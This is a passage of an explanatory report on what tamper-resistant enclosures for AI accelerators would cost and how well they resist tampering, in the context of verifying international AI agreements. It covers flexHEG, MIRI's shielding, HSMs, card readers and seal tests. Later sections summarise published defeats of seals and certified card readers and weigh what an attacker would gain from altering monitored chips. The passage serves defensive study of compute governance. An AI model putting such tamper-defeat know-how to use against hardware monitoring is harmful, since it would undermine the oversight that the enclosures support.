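MIRI's metal box is mainly meant to block signals, and it has doors for maintenance. A technician could open a server inside and alter a GPU without leaving a mark on the box. The design relies on guards, cameras and unannounced inspections to catch such tampering, so the $61–260 per GPU pays for one layer of protection in a building that is already monitored. A tamper-evident enclosure around a single card would have to reveal the tampering by itself.

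The cost per GPU is also low because the GPUs share equipment. On average, nine GPUs share each filtered power cable, and all 576 share one outer wall. A card enclosed on its own would need at least one filter, one sensor and a complete wall. These parts would be smaller than the versions for eight racks, but they would cost far more than 1/576 as much.

The total, which the author labels as work in progress, leaves out several costs, including guards and inspections. Dismantling ten racks to look for hidden transmitters could destroy about $40 million of hardware each time, enough to buy the parts for at least 266 groups of eight racks. The total also leaves out the network taps that would do the monitoring, which the author treats as a separate problem.

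The cost also depends on the workload. To stop the owner from hiding signals in the light that leaves the enclosure, inspectors could convert all of it to electrical signals and back at the boundary. That might take a handful of optical transceivers for a group of racks that only runs trained models, but it would take hundreds of fast ones for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model. The author estimates that these would add a single-digit percentage to the cost of the servers. Even 1% would be $320,000, more than twice the top of the headline range.

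If the parts for a shared enclosure actually cost $320,000 for the transceivers and $150,000 for the rest, the total would be about 1.5% of the price of the racks, or $816 per GPU. By Petrie and Aarne's tolerances, that would be hard to justify in a voluntary scheme, but acceptable under regulation if guards and inspections did not add too much.

### Replacing chips instead of retrofitting them

These estimates assume that the chips already in use can be protected. The alternative is to replace them with chips that have better security built in. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 working paper by researchers at RAND and elsewhere, gives the example of buying four million H100s at $30,000 each, which would cost $120 billion. Nvidia shipped roughly that many data-centre GPUs in 2023, according to one estimate. The paper raises the possibility of replacement because manufacturers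 usually can't repair a flaw in a chip's circuits after making it, and a state determined to hide a violation would look for such flaws.

The $120 billion covers only purchases, so the net cost could be higher or lower. Installation and lost working time would add to it. But an owner who had to replace old H100s would probably get newer chips with more computing power, and might be able to sell the old ones for uses outside the agreement.

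By comparison, parts at $61–260 per GPU would cost between $240 million and $1 billion for four million GPUs. The comparison is rough, because H100s usually sit in servers of eight and MIRI's shielding does not repair a flawed chip. But even at ten times MIRI's highest figure, the parts would cost less than a tenth of the replacement cost. This is a strong reason to try retrofitting first, at least where guards can protect the site.

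Governments could also wait for old chips to be replaced. Petrie and Aarne estimate that designers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading accelerators. Using Epoch AI's figures, they add 2.7–3.9 years for a new generation to displace the old one from frontier work, for a total of 3.7–7.9 years. Buyers would have bought new chips in that time anyway, so the only extra cost would be the added hardware, but the rule would have large gaps until the end of the decade or later. Many old chips would also move to less demanding work, and a mandate for new hardware alone would not cover them.

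### Companies and grant recipients

TamperSec develops enclosures for AI hardware as a commercial product, so it may be the closest to having a real price. It says the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications to AI chips, which would stop an attacker from extracting data, stealing a model or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. Its engineering job advert mentions sensor layers and conductive traces, which suggests a design related to the mesh enclosures that protect cryptographic hardware. The company's description includes no price, production cost or test result, and none seems to be public elsewhere.

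Philanthropic funders have paid for some of the early research. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) describes a grant round for projects to show that flexHEGs are feasible and develop the technology further. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson funded the round. Longterm Wiki, an online reference that tracks grants, also lists $500,000 from Tallinn in 2024 for the company Saturn Data to prototype flexHEGs.

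At $300,000 per person-year, that grant would pay for less than two years of one engineer's work, slightly under the minimum that Petrie and Aarne give for the enclosure alone. The grant was for research, so its size doesn't indicate what a unit would cost. No grant recipient appears to have published a unit cost.

### Where the estimates agree

The table sets out what each figure covers and whom it is meant to guard against.

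| Source and date | Figure | Basis | Boundary | Assumed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie and colleagues, August 2024 | Under $5,000 per prototype | Build target with off-the-shelf parts | One accelerator | A state, though the prototype was not meant to stop one |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 1–2%, 5% or 20% tolerated | Rough guess | Cost of the whole data centre | Not specific to one attacker |
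| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | 2–10 person-years for the enclosure | Authors' judgement | Left open, from a chip to a rack or more | A company or state avoiding detection |
| Petrie and Aarne, April 2025 | $10–100 million for the programme | Authors' judgement | Leading accelerators | A company or state avoiding detection |
| *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, July 2025 | $120 billion to replace chips | Price times quantity | No enclosure | A state hiding a violation |
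| MIRI, May 2026 | $35,000–150,000 in parts | Component prices, three-week study | Eight racks in a guarded site | A state avoiding detection |
| Institute for Progress, undated | About $30 million for a prototype programme | Authors' judgement | AI chip and guarantee processor | Not specified |

The estimates for flagship hardware are broadly consistent and suggest that parts should not be the main obstacle. MIRI's total is below 1% of the price of the racks, Petrie and colleagues saw no reason to expect expensive enclosures, and O'Gara and colleagues thought it plausible that security features would add only a small percentage to the cost of leading-edge chips. The development estimates are also similar, at a few years of adapting known methods and a cost that large chipmakers could easily afford. The costs of integration, filters, guards and inspections are less certain.

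This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. Petrie and Aarne worked on both flexHEG reports, the Institute for Progress essay comes from the same circle, and MIRI published both Scher and Thiergart's timeline and the parts estimate. None of these figures comes from a finished enclosure running in a data centre.

These sources also contain very little about cheap hardware. In its *Application Announcement* (2024), the Survival and Flourishing Fund asked for work on accelerators used in large-scale training. The RAND working paper covers the use of thousands of high-end chips for months at a time, and MIRI's design starts at eight racks. The 2024 prototype is a partial exception because its AI processor had to cost less than $5,000, which is closer to the price of an inference card than a flagship. If the other parts made up a quarter of the prototype's cost, they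 would have cost a third as much as the processor.

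## What protected devices already on sale cost

Banks have long bought computers that detect tampering and erase their secret data, and many shops use a cheaper kind, the card payment terminal. None of these devices can train a large AI model, but their prices are better evidence than a forecast because people actually pay them. The prices range from less than $100 to $12,000, and each covers a whole product, of which the protection is only one part.

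### Hardware security modules

A hardware security module, or HSM, is a small computer that stores cryptographic keys and uses them on request without releasing them. A bank might use one to check the PINs that customers enter at cash machines. The FIPS 140 standard grades such devices from 1 to 4. A level 3 device has to react when someone opens a cover or door. Few products reach level 4, which requires protection that surrounds the module and detects penetration from any direction. A level 4 module must also cope with abnormal voltages and temperatures.

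Some of those few are IBM cards that plug into a server. The latest public price seems to be ten years old. Morgan (2016), in *IBM Tweaks More Power Systems Peripherals*, gives $12,000 for the IBM 4767, which NIST's *Certificate #3164* rates at level 4. Adjusted for general inflation, that is roughly $16,000 today. IBM's *How to Order* gives no price for the current model, the 4770, and refers buyers to a sales representative.

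These cards are small and use little power compared with AI hardware. IBM lists a maximum draw of 23.44 watts for both the 4767 and the 4770, while an Nvidia B200 can draw about fifty times as much. The 4770 is a half-height, half-length card, which means it measures at most about 17 by 7 centimetres. If it takes up a single slot, everything inside the security boundary fits into about 170 cubic centimetres.

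IBM doesn't say how much of the $12,000 pays for the protection, and the card includes plenty of other expensive things. The 4770, for instance, has a chip designed by IBM and two pairs of processors that run in lock step and compare results on every cycle. It also comes with specialised software for payment processing.

Morgan lists a 100-gigabit network card for the same family of IBM servers at $3,990. Subtracting that from the HSM's price leaves $8,010, a very generous upper limit on the price of the enclosure. This calculation assumes that the HSM's custom electronics and software are worth no more than a network card, and it assigns the rest of the price, including IBM's profit, to the enclosure.

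The price of the previous model, the 4765, suggests that the true figure is much lower. That card cost $9,250 and also had a level 4 rating, so its price already covered a complete tamper-responsive enclosure. The 4767 cost $2,750 more and had about twice the cryptographic performance. Either the extra speed was expensive or IBM thought customers would pay for it. Customers had little choice, since IBM could no longer get the old card's cryptographic chips and had told customers that only 200 cards were left worldwide.

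A third comparison isolates the price of certification. Yubico, a maker of security keys, has listed its YubiHSM 2, an HSM about the size of a fingernail, at $650 and a version with FIPS level 3 certification at $950. The two have nearly the same hardware, and the certified version has no better enclosure, so most of the $300 difference pays for certification. That difference is almost half the price of the uncertified device.

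The official fees are too small to explain such premiums. Even spread over only a thousand cards, NIST's maximum fee of $23,000 comes to $23 each, or 0.2% of $12,000. If the testing laboratory charged another $200,000, which is an assumed figure, the total would still be only $223 per card. The engineering needed to pass the tests probably costs far more, and makers have to recover that cost from the short production runs of a specialised product.

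Certificates also expire. NIST's *Certificate #4558*, which covers one version of the 4770, had a sunset date of 21 September 2026, after which US agencies are not supposed to put the module into new systems. A certificate that lasts about five years suits an HSM that stays on sale for that long, but Nvidia releases new data-centre chips far more often. A mandate that required a new certificate for every accelerator model would repeat the cost of certification several times in the same period. One certified housing that fitted several generations would avoid most of that repeated cost.

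The card's price also excludes some of the cost of using it. On ordinary servers, IBM requires two smart card readers and at least two smart cards to manage the 4770. It recommends that no single person control the device. Its example of a strict policy, which includes backups and separate test and production systems, requires 24 smart cards. A data centre could presumably spread that cost over many modules. If the accelerators were scattered among thousands of owners, someone would have to manage the keys remotely.

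IBM also specifies a thermally insulated shipping box with gel packs, because the card's sensors may permanently disable it if it gets too cold or too hot. The lower limit in storage is 1°C, so leaving an unused card in an unheated warehouse in winter could permanently disable it.

### A protected server, and a home-made one

Private Machines protects general-purpose computers, which is closer to what an AI accelerator would need than IBM's cards, which protect a computer that does cryptography. sec-certs' *ENFORCER R1*, an entry in a database of security certificates, describes a standalone level 4 enclosure that immediately erases the keys inside when someone tampers with it. Customers can run key management on it or build other applications for data centres.

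The certificate covers four hardware versions, with the codes A2SDi, X10SDV, M11SDV and X11SDV in their names. These codes match four families of small server boards that Supermicro sells commercially. If the devices use those boards, Private Machines has fitted one enclosure design around quite different Intel and AMD processors. The smallest boards in those families are 17 centimetres square, so the protected volume is probably a litre or more, several times that of IBM's card.

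Such a product would be ideal for measuring the cost of protection, because anyone could look up the price of the bare board and subtract it from the product's price. But Private Machines doesn't seem to publish a price for the R1 or for the ENFORCER SRX1, the protected server that HashiCorp lists. The R1's certificate reached its sunset date in May 2026. A successor, the R2, was awaiting review under the newer FIPS 140-3 in September 2025, according to sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*.

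Ladar Levison and Honimbo, in *Booby Trapping Boxes*, a talk at the DEF CON hacker conference, complain of paying too much for "five-year-old technology" in commercial products and describe a home-made alternative. Levison runs Lavabit, an encrypted email service, and wanted to keep servers in buildings that other people control. They started with a Dell R710 server, which has a built-in switch that detects when someone removes the lid. Honimbo defeated the switch on stage by sliding a thin strip of metal through a hole under a label.

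They then added their own protection. They covered connectors and exposed contacts with epoxy strong enough that removing it should destroy the machine. They hid extra switches in places that an attacker couldn't learn from Dell's manuals, and connected them to a small microcontroller. They also used sensors already in the server, since a change in fan speed or temperature can reveal that someone has opened the case.

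The added parts probably cost less than $100, roughly 1% of the price of IBM's card, though Levison and Honimbo give no figure. They were aiming for some of the guarantees of level 4 rather than a certificate, and their switches leave gaps that a continuous mesh would not. The work also took skill and time on each machine, and it went wrong at least once, when they lost the hard drives they had planned to bring to the talk because they had not tested their switches first. A factory could do the same work more cheaply and consistently, but anyone could then find the sensor positions by buying a second unit and taking it apart.

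### Payment card readers

Shop card readers are the best evidence that cheap devices can carry this protection. The card industry's PIN Transaction Security standard, PCI PTS, requires PIN-entry devices to detect tampering, erase their secrets at once and stop working. Card companies are in much the same position as a government that regulates AI chips, because they can't assume that a device's owner is honest, and the device may spend years on an unguarded counter.

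In a typical card reader, a secure microcontroller keeps the keys in a small memory powered by a coin-sized battery. Contacts under the casing open when someone lifts it, and fine conductive tracks run around the keypad, the card slot and the chip. The microcontroller wipes the keys if the contacts open, or if a drill breaks a track or joins two together. The battery keeps this protection working while the reader is switched off. This makes the enclosure tamper-responsive, which is more than a mandate for tamper evidence alone would require.

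All this fits into a very cheap product. PayPal has listed its Zettle reader, which has its own keypad, at $79 in the United States and has sold new customers their first one for $29. Neither price may reflect what the reader costs to make, because PayPal takes a percentage of every payment and can afford to sell readers at a loss. Standalone terminals with a screen and a printer sell for more, mostly for reasons unrelated to security. Square has listed one at $299.

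Makers don't appear to publish the cost of the mesh, contacts, battery and secure microcontroller, and there seems to be no public teardown that lists it separately. A reader also needs a keypad, a radio, a main battery, a case and card-reading electronics, so the security parts can hardly account for most of the cost. If they account for a quarter of the $79 retail price, they cost about $20. That share is a guess, but a figure several times higher would be hard to reconcile with the price.

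At $20, the protection is cheap in dollars and expensive as a share. A quarter of the price is far above the 5% tolerance for regulated hardware. Shops put up with it because every approved reader has the same protection and a shop can't take card payments without one. With F = $20 and r at 0.5%, the cost model gives these results for edge accelerators:

| Tolerated share | Lowest qualifying price |
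|---|---|
| 1% | $4,000 |
| 2% | About $1,330 |
| 5% | About $440 |
| 20% | About $100 |

If a maker could protect an edge module as cheaply as a card reader, a 5% tolerance would include many of the more expensive modules, and a 20% tolerance would include nearly all of them. Whether a maker could do this depends on how closely the module resembles a card reader.

Size is the smallest problem, because many edge modules are smaller than a reader. Heat is a bigger problem. A reader's heat escapes through its plastic case, and the heat from a camera chip that draws two or three watts could too, but a robot's main computer may draw tens of watts and need a metal path through the enclosure wall. Data is a problem mainly for modules that send out video, because their encryption hardware has to keep up with the video stream.

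The cost of testing and approving a design is spread over every unit sold, so it also matters how many designs there are. The payment industry ships tens of millions of devices a year, and a successful model can stay on sale for several years. If testing and approving one card reader design cost $200,000, as assumed for the HSM, that would add 20 cents per reader over a run of a million. Edge AI modules come in many more shapes, and some sell only in the thousands. At 5,000 units, the same $200,000 would add $40 per module, twice the assumed cost of the protection itself.

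The most important difference between card readers and AI accelerators is what the enclosure has to protect. In a card reader, it protects the keys, the keypad and the path between them. Many newer terminals run their apps on a separate processor outside the protected area, because an attacker who controls that processor still can't read the PIN. Under an AI mandate, the enclosure has to stop an owner from changing or bypassing the accelerator itself. Reader-style protection for the guarantee processor could cost around $20, but it would leave the accelerator and its connection to that processor exposed.

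Erasing keys is also a more effective penalty for tampering with a payment reader than with an edge accelerator. The reader can't process payments without its keys, but the accelerator could still run a model unless its firmware depended on them.

Card readers therefore show that a factory can put live tamper sensors around a small, cool part for very little money, even when the finished product costs less than $100. They are weaker evidence about the cost of enclosing a whole AI module, and weaker still for hotter modules.

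### Protection inside the chip package

Putting the barrier on the chip itself avoids some of these problems. The smallest examples are secure elements, chips that store a key for a phone accessory or a household device. Many have a layer of fine wires over their circuits that detects probing, and they can cost about a dollar or less in volume. A sensing layer can therefore be very cheap when it covers only a few square millimetres. But a secure element runs almost no software and protects nothing outside the chip.

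AMD's tamper-resistant Versal chips are AI accelerators with chip-level protection. According to TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, a copy of AMD's press release, the chips deliver up to 369 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That is at most about a fifth of an H100's peak.

AMD's design protects the back of the chip with a bonded sensor die. In most high-performance chips, the transistors face down towards the circuit board, which leaves plain silicon facing up. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so an attacker who removes the lid can shine a laser through the back to watch or disturb the circuits. The sensor die shields the whole back from such attacks and detects them, and the chip won't boot without it.

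AMD has also improved the chip's defences against voltage glitches, which can let altered firmware pass a signature check. It added a second detector that covers glitches hitting two power supplies at once. Other additions include a sensor that monitors ageing in memory cells, to help protect keys, and hardware for signature methods that should resist quantum computers.

The bonded die doesn't cover the front of the chip, the circuit board, memory outside the package or the cables that carry data in and out. AMD can encrypt some of that traffic, but an owner could still swap the parts around the chip or feed the chip false sensor data. Petrie and Aarne think a chip-level enclosure may improve security because it leaves less surface to attack, but that a larger one may still be necessary to keep tools away from the chip. AMD claims only that its design reduces the need for separate enclosures.

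AMD has not announced a price, and the first samples are due in the second half of 2027. Customers who need this level of protection now usually build their own from mechanical enclosures, custom chips and other components. AMD's sales pitch says this adds development cost, specialist staff, verification work and the risk of a redesign. These are nearly all one-time costs, which AMD can spread across every customer. AMD has an interest in making the alternative sound expensive, but its claim is consistent with the high prices of HSMs.

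The extra silicon might cost $15 per sensor die, before bonding and testing. This guess assumes a 300-square-millimetre die made on an older process at $3,000 per wafer, with each wafer yielding about 200 dies. By the same method, a flagship with two 800-square-millimetre dies would need about $94 of sensor silicon. None of these inputs comes from AMD.

By this calculation, a bonded sensor die gets cheaper as the chip gets smaller, whereas much of the cost of a separate enclosure is fixed. Chip-level protection could therefore suit small accelerators better than an enclosure would, provided they sell in large enough numbers to pay for the design. On a flagship accelerator, the sensor die would sit between the transistors and the cooler, and each failed bond would waste a more expensive chip.

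The Versal chips may eventually provide the clearest measurement of how much protection adds to the price of AI hardware. There will be three protected models, each with a standard counterpart that is already on sale and fits the same position on a board. Once AMD publishes prices, subtracting the standard chip's price from the protected chip's will give the premium for three chips of different sizes. This premium will probably overstate the cost of the sensor die, because the protected versions have other security improvements and AMD is aiming them at customers who are used to paying for security.

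### Using these prices for AI accelerators

The table compares the products. All the listed prices are observed, but the last column contains estimates and calculations.

| Product | Listed price | What the barrier protects | Likely cost of protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 4767 | $12,000 in 2016 | A cryptographic computer of about 23 watts | Well under $8,010 (calculated ceiling) |
| ENFORCER R1 | Not public | A small general-purpose server | Unknown |
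| Zettle reader | $79, or $29 for a first reader | Keys, keypad and card slot | About $20 (guess) |
| AMD Versal tamper-resistant chips | Not yet announced | The back of one AI chip | About $15 for the silicon (illustrative) |

With a tolerance of 5% and r at 0.5%, the lowest qualifying price would be $178,000 if F were the HSM ceiling (the first figure in the last column) and about $440 if F were the card reader figure (the third). A $178,000 cutoff would exclude every accelerator on the market, while a $440 cutoff would include all flagships and practically all inference cards. Market prices alone aren't enough to set a mandate's cutoff.

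The sensors and mesh are unlikely to explain the high price of an HSM, since card readers that contain them sell for $79. The price more likely reflects small production runs, specialised engineering, certification and customers who would lose far more from a stolen key than they pay for the card. A mandate for AI accelerators would at least make the production runs larger, since Nvidia sells data-centre GPUs by the million.

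A data centre could buy some of the protection off the shelf. One $12,000 HSM shared by the eight GPUs in a typical server costs $1,500 per GPU. That is 5% of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, which uses up the whole tolerance and leaves nothing for enclosing the GPUs. Shared by the 72 GPUs of a Vera Rubin rack, the HSM costs $167 per GPU, or about 0.6%. It could sign reports and hold the keys, but its connection is far too slow for it to inspect the GPUs' traffic. IBM lists the 4770 with four lanes of PCIe 1.1, which implies about 8 gigabits per second in each direction. Petrie and Aarne want at least 800 gigabits per second for each accelerator.

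None of these products has had to cover the cost of proving itself to people who distrust its maker. A bank that buys an HSM trusts IBM and a government-approved laboratory. Levison, who worried about government-backed attackers, was reluctant to rely on a sealed module whose maker's largest customer might be that same government. Two rival states that signed an AI treaty would have the same worry about each other's chips, so Petrie and Aarne want outsiders to be able to check that the hardware has no back doors or deliberate flaws. Opening a design to hostile inspectors, and then proving that millions of finished units match it, could cost more than the mesh.

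## Tests of how much protection the money buys

A card reader's protection may cost only $20, but a cheap enclosure is wasted money if the owner can open it without leaving a trace. Some physical barrier is necessary, because Schneier's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that confidential computing on current server chips does not withstand cheap physical attacks. Nobody seems to have published an attempt to defeat an enclosure around an AI accelerator, so the nearest evidence comes from tests of seals, card readers and sensing meshes.

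### Seals at every price

A team at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, spent more than a decade testing seals. The team counted a seal as defeated only if an attacker could remove it and reseal the container, with the original or a copy, without being detected.

The largest published round of tests covers 244 types of seal, whose prices differ by a factor of up to 10,000. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) reports that the team defeated all of them. The fastest attack on each seal took one practised person with low-tech tools a mean of 1.4 minutes and a median of 43 seconds. Tools and supplies cost an average of $78 for the first attack and 62 cents for each repeat. The team needed an average of 2.3 hours to devise a successful attack, though becoming good at it often took much longer. Half of the seals served critical, high-security purposes,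 and 46 were in use somewhere in the world for nuclear safeguards, according to *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2006).

Expensive seals barely lasted longer than cheap ones. The correlation between price and the time taken to defeat a seal was 0.10, so price accounted for about 1% of the variation. Each extra dollar per seal added an average of 0.3 seconds. At that rate, an extra minute would cost $200, which would be a bad purchase for both a $30,000 accelerator (0.7% of its price) and a $250 edge module (80% of its price).

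The earlier rounds had similar results. *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals* covers 79 types of seal, *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices* (Johnston and Garcia) covers 94, and *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) covers 198. The team defeated every seal each time. After one of these rounds, Los Alamos National Laboratory said the researchers had expected the most expensive seals to be the hardest to defeat. The same team ran all four rounds, which probably overlap, so their results are not independent.

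The tests may even overstate how well the seals work. Johnston and Garcia note in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that security managers often send their best inspectors to such experiments, and that these inspectors are on high alert. Even so, specialists can miss tampering. At one conference, Johnston's group showed 72 tamper-detection experts a set of food and drug packages, some of which a student had tampered with, and the experts did no better than chance at spotting the tampering.

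Better procedures would help more than better seals. About 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures. These more often changed how people install and inspect the seal than the seal itself. Another 27% had countermeasures that were feasible but harder or more expensive. In the round with 198 seals, though, the team knew of no way to detect about 15% of its 289 successful attacks, even with advanced forensics.

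In *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2005) expects that every seal will always be beatable, but says that a seal can still detect tampering effectively if its users are diligent and know the likely attacks. Those conditions are much easier to meet in a data centre, where one trained inspector can check thousands of accelerators, than for edge modules, where sending an inspector to a single $250 module could cost more than the module.

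Good design might make cheap seals stronger. Johnston and Warner's team built five prototype electronic seals, each with $5–20 of parts at retail prices. Each seal stores a secret and erases it when it detects an opening, so an intruder has no mark to hide. A PUF enclosure works on a similar principle. If the $8 of parts in one prototype were the only fixed cost, the lowest qualifying price would be about $180 at a tolerance of 5% and r = 0.5%. Johnston and colleagues rate the prototypes' security as medium to high, but call these ratings speculation because none of the designs is finished. The $8 prototype detects light, so it works best in a nearly light-tight container, which a fan-cooled server is not.

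### Two certified card readers

Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson's *Thinking inside the box* (2008) reports the best-known independent test of cheap certified hardware. They bought two units of each of two card reader models that were widespread in British shops, paying less than $20 per unit online. Both models had passed Visa's security evaluation, which required a reader to meet at least one of four requirements. Either defeating the tamper detection had to cost more than $25,000 per reader, or planting a device to steal PINs had to trigger detection, take more than ten hours or cost more than $25,000.

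Neither model met any of the four criteria. The attack took minutes with some practice and needed only very cheap materials. The researchers then repeated it on one of the models in a London shop, for a BBC programme, without setting off the tamper detection.

Drimer and colleagues found that the cheap protection in both readers kept stored keys fairly safe and that most of the individual safeguards worked as intended. Customers' card details and PINs were still exposed because the designers had combined the safeguards poorly. Reader-style protection for the guarantee processor alone would have a similar weakness, because the keys would be safe but the signed reports might be false.

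The test also shows that a certificate is weak evidence of strength. In *Failures of Tamper-Proofing in PIN Entry Devices* (2009), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson blame the incentives, because manufacturers choose and pay the laboratories that evaluate their products. They add that the licensing agencies appear never to have revoked a laboratory's licence, and they doubt that anyone could build a compact, low-cost reader that met the requirements. A government could remove the laboratories' conflict of interest by choosing them itself, but stricter testing would probably raise the one-time cost D.

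The British banks' trade association, APACS, refused to withdraw the readers. It argued that the attack was harder than the researchers had described, and uneconomical because criminals had simpler options. But Drimer and colleagues cite a court case in which tampering with readers had brought in £2 million. APACS was still right to consider whether the attack was profitable, since a weak device may be adequate if nobody gains much by defeating it.

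### How small a hole a sensing wall can detect

Research on PUF enclosures measures how sensitive they are to tampering rather than how long they take to defeat. Garb and colleagues draw on measurements of 50 wraparound envelopes and 115 covers that protect only one side of a board. Both designs are meant to detect holes 0.25 to 0.3 millimetres across. Smaller holes generally require other countermeasures, because improving the error correction does not help against them.

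Temperature changes limit how sensitive the wall can be. The electronics record each of the wall's 128 values on a scale from −10,000 to +10,000 points, and ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 129 points. When the temperature rose from 20°C to 60°C, most values changed by up to 700 points and the largest change was 1,500. Earlier designers divided the scale into 500-point steps, so heat alone can push a value into the wrong step.

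Drilling scrambles the values near the hole, while heat changes values all over the wall. After a correction for shifts that affect whole groups of electrodes, heating a cover from 0°C to 60°C raised the standard deviation of its values by 207 points, and drilling raised it by 787. This gap lets the error correction repair the effects of heat without also repairing the damage from a drill.

The gap would probably narrow in a hotter device. Garb and colleagues measured only up to 60°C, but they cite a commercial security module that has to work at up to 100°C, and AI accelerators often run hotter than 60°C. They also used a large, accurate measuring circuit. The 5-millimetre chip that would suit a product is faster but less accurate, so a maker who saved money on the electronics might lose some sensitivity.

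A stronger key requires more sensing cells. In simulations, Garb and colleagues' method reached up to 100 bits of security, below the standard 128. Maringer and Hiller calculate that 128 bits requires at least 459 cells. They also calculate that 1,400 cells, about eleven times as many as the copper envelope has, would be enough even if an attack destroyed 18% of them.

The wall must also avoid false alarms. Maringer and Hiller want the chance of rebuilding the wrong key to be below one in a million, or even one in a billion, each time the device starts. At one in a million, a fleet of a million modules that each started once a day would have about 365 failures a year. Even if every failure destroyed a module, the annual loss would be about 0.04% of the fleet, well below the 0.5% assumed in the cost model. It may be harder to keep the failure rate that low through years of ageing and humidity.

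### Matching strength to the attacker's gain

An enclosure is strong enough if breaking it costs an attacker more than they gain. Altering one flagship accelerator frees far more computing power than altering one edge module, so a weaker and cheaper enclosure might be enough for the module.

Suppose an attacker would pay v for one H100-equivalent of unmonitored computing power, and each device provides h. Developing the attack costs K, and carrying it out costs m per device. An attack on n devices is worthwhile if:

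K/n + m < vh

If v is $26,000, the H100 price used in the cost model, defeating an H100's enclosure has to cost at least $26,000 to deter the attacker. For a module with 0.02 H100-equivalents, $520 is enough. Visa's $25,000 requirement would be about right for the H100 and nearly 50 times the amount necessary for the module.

An attacker who learns to defeat one cheap module can repeat the method on thousands, so the development cost per module, K/n in the formula, shrinks as n grows. Suppose the method costs $100,000 to develop and $20 to use on each module. Altering 50 modules would cost $101,000 and free one H100-equivalent, at more than three times the price of an H100. Altering 50,000 would cost $1.1 million and free 1,000 H100-equivalents at $1,100 each, about 4% of the price of an H100.

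The reply applies to flagships too, since they also sell in large numbers. It means that an enclosure's protection can't depend on its design being hard to work out. The cost of each repeat attack, m, has to be high enough on its own, and for the seals in the Los Alamos tests it was far too low. At 62 cents and 1.4 minutes per seal, an attacker could defeat the seals on 50 modules for $31 in 70 minutes. A secret shared by every module would be worse still, because one successful attack could bring m close to zero for all the others.

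Repeating the attack on 50,000 modules, at ten minutes each, would take about 8,300 hours, or roughly four person-years. The attacker would also have to collect and connect the modules, which would still be poorly suited to training a large model. The more devices an attacker alters, the more likely inspectors are to find one when they check a sample. Petrie and Aarne rely on such detection when they accept tamper evidence for verification.

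A module's enclosure can reasonably be weaker than a flagship's, provided that every module has its own key and takes real work to defeat. Using weaker enclosures reduces the enclosure share only up to a point, because the cost of an enclosure falls more slowly than the required strength, which falls in proportion to computing power.

The same reasoning makes shared enclosures less attractive. If one wall surrounds 72 GPUs, a single breach could free all 72. With v at $26,000 and each GPU counted as only one H100-equivalent, defeating the wall would have to cost about $1.9 million. Sharing saves money on parts, but some of the saving may have to go into a stronger wall.

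Another argument for cheaper protection on cheap devices is that false alarms matter less there. Johnston and Garcia say a high rate may be acceptable when the protected items are inexpensive and easy to discard. This works for a bottle of pills but is less convincing for an edge module, because a false alarm might stop a delivery robot and require a technician's visit.

The most important unknown for flagships is what it would cost a state to defeat the enclosure on each additional device. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find this cost difficult to estimate. They know of no public break of the level 4 devices sold by IBM and Private Machines, though an older IBM cryptographic processor was broken. If altering each additional flagship cost $1,000, the enclosure would hardly deter a state, but if it cost $100,000, the state would do better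 to buy or make chips outside the agreement.

### What laboratory tests leave unknown about AI-sized enclosures

A rack 0.6 metres wide, 1.1 metres deep and 2.2 metres tall has a surface of nearly 9 square metres, more than 500 times that of the copper envelope. The laboratory circuit takes 50 milliseconds to read one enclosure. With the same density of electrodes, it would need about 26 seconds to read the whole rack. Many circuits working in parallel would be faster but cost more. No published test shows whether a mesh of that size would stay as sensitive or produce more false alarms.

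The temperature tests also leave out much of what happens around an accelerator, where heat output changes with the workload and one part of the wall could be much hotter than another. A real enclosure also has openings for air vents, coolant pipes and thick bundles of cable. These openings may be its weakest places, but the drilling data come from covers without them.

The PUF studies also don't report what it would cost to defeat a complete product, and any such figure would be only an upper limit. Johnston and Garcia note that a vulnerability test has no clear end, because the best attack may remain undiscovered. If a team fails to break an enclosure in six months, that is some evidence of its strength, but a better team might break it in a week.

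Thorough testing also uses up hardware. Johnston and Garcia say that the most effective assessments need dozens or even hundreds of samples, some of which the testers destroy. A hundred $30,000 accelerators would cost $3 million, compared with $25,000 for a hundred $250 modules. Testers could save money by putting heaters or broken chips inside the flagship enclosures, as long as the substitutes behaved enough like working accelerators. Attackers can also buy the $250 modules to practise on, so both testers and attackers will probably make more attempts on a module's enclosure than on a flagship's.

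## Heat, repair and inspection in operation

After an enclosure passes its tests, it has to surround a working accelerator for years. Heat has to escape through it, and technicians have to deal with hardware failures inside it. If the enclosure only records tampering, someone also has to inspect it in person. No operator seems to have published these costs for enclosed AI hardware, but several have published detailed records of how often ordinary accelerators fail.

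### Getting the heat out

If the enclosure wall sits between the chip and its cooler, the temperature difference across the wall equals the chip's power times the wall's thermal resistance. A wall with a resistance of 0.01°C per watt would make a 1,200-watt B200 run 12°C hotter and a 5-watt edge chip 0.05°C hotter. The B200 would then need colder water or have to slow down.

If the enclosure wall sits outside the cooler, cooling one B200 takes about 66 litres of air a second, assuming the air warms by 15°C on its way through. That requires a large vent, which someone could also insert tools through. MIRI's design blocks a straight path into its shielded box by running air, water and cables through conduits with at least two right-angle bends. Petrie and Aarne's metal foam would also block a straight path, and they suggest using radio to sense the foam's exact shape, so that drilling through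 the vent would set off the detector. Both the bends and the foam obstruct airflow, so the fans would need more power.

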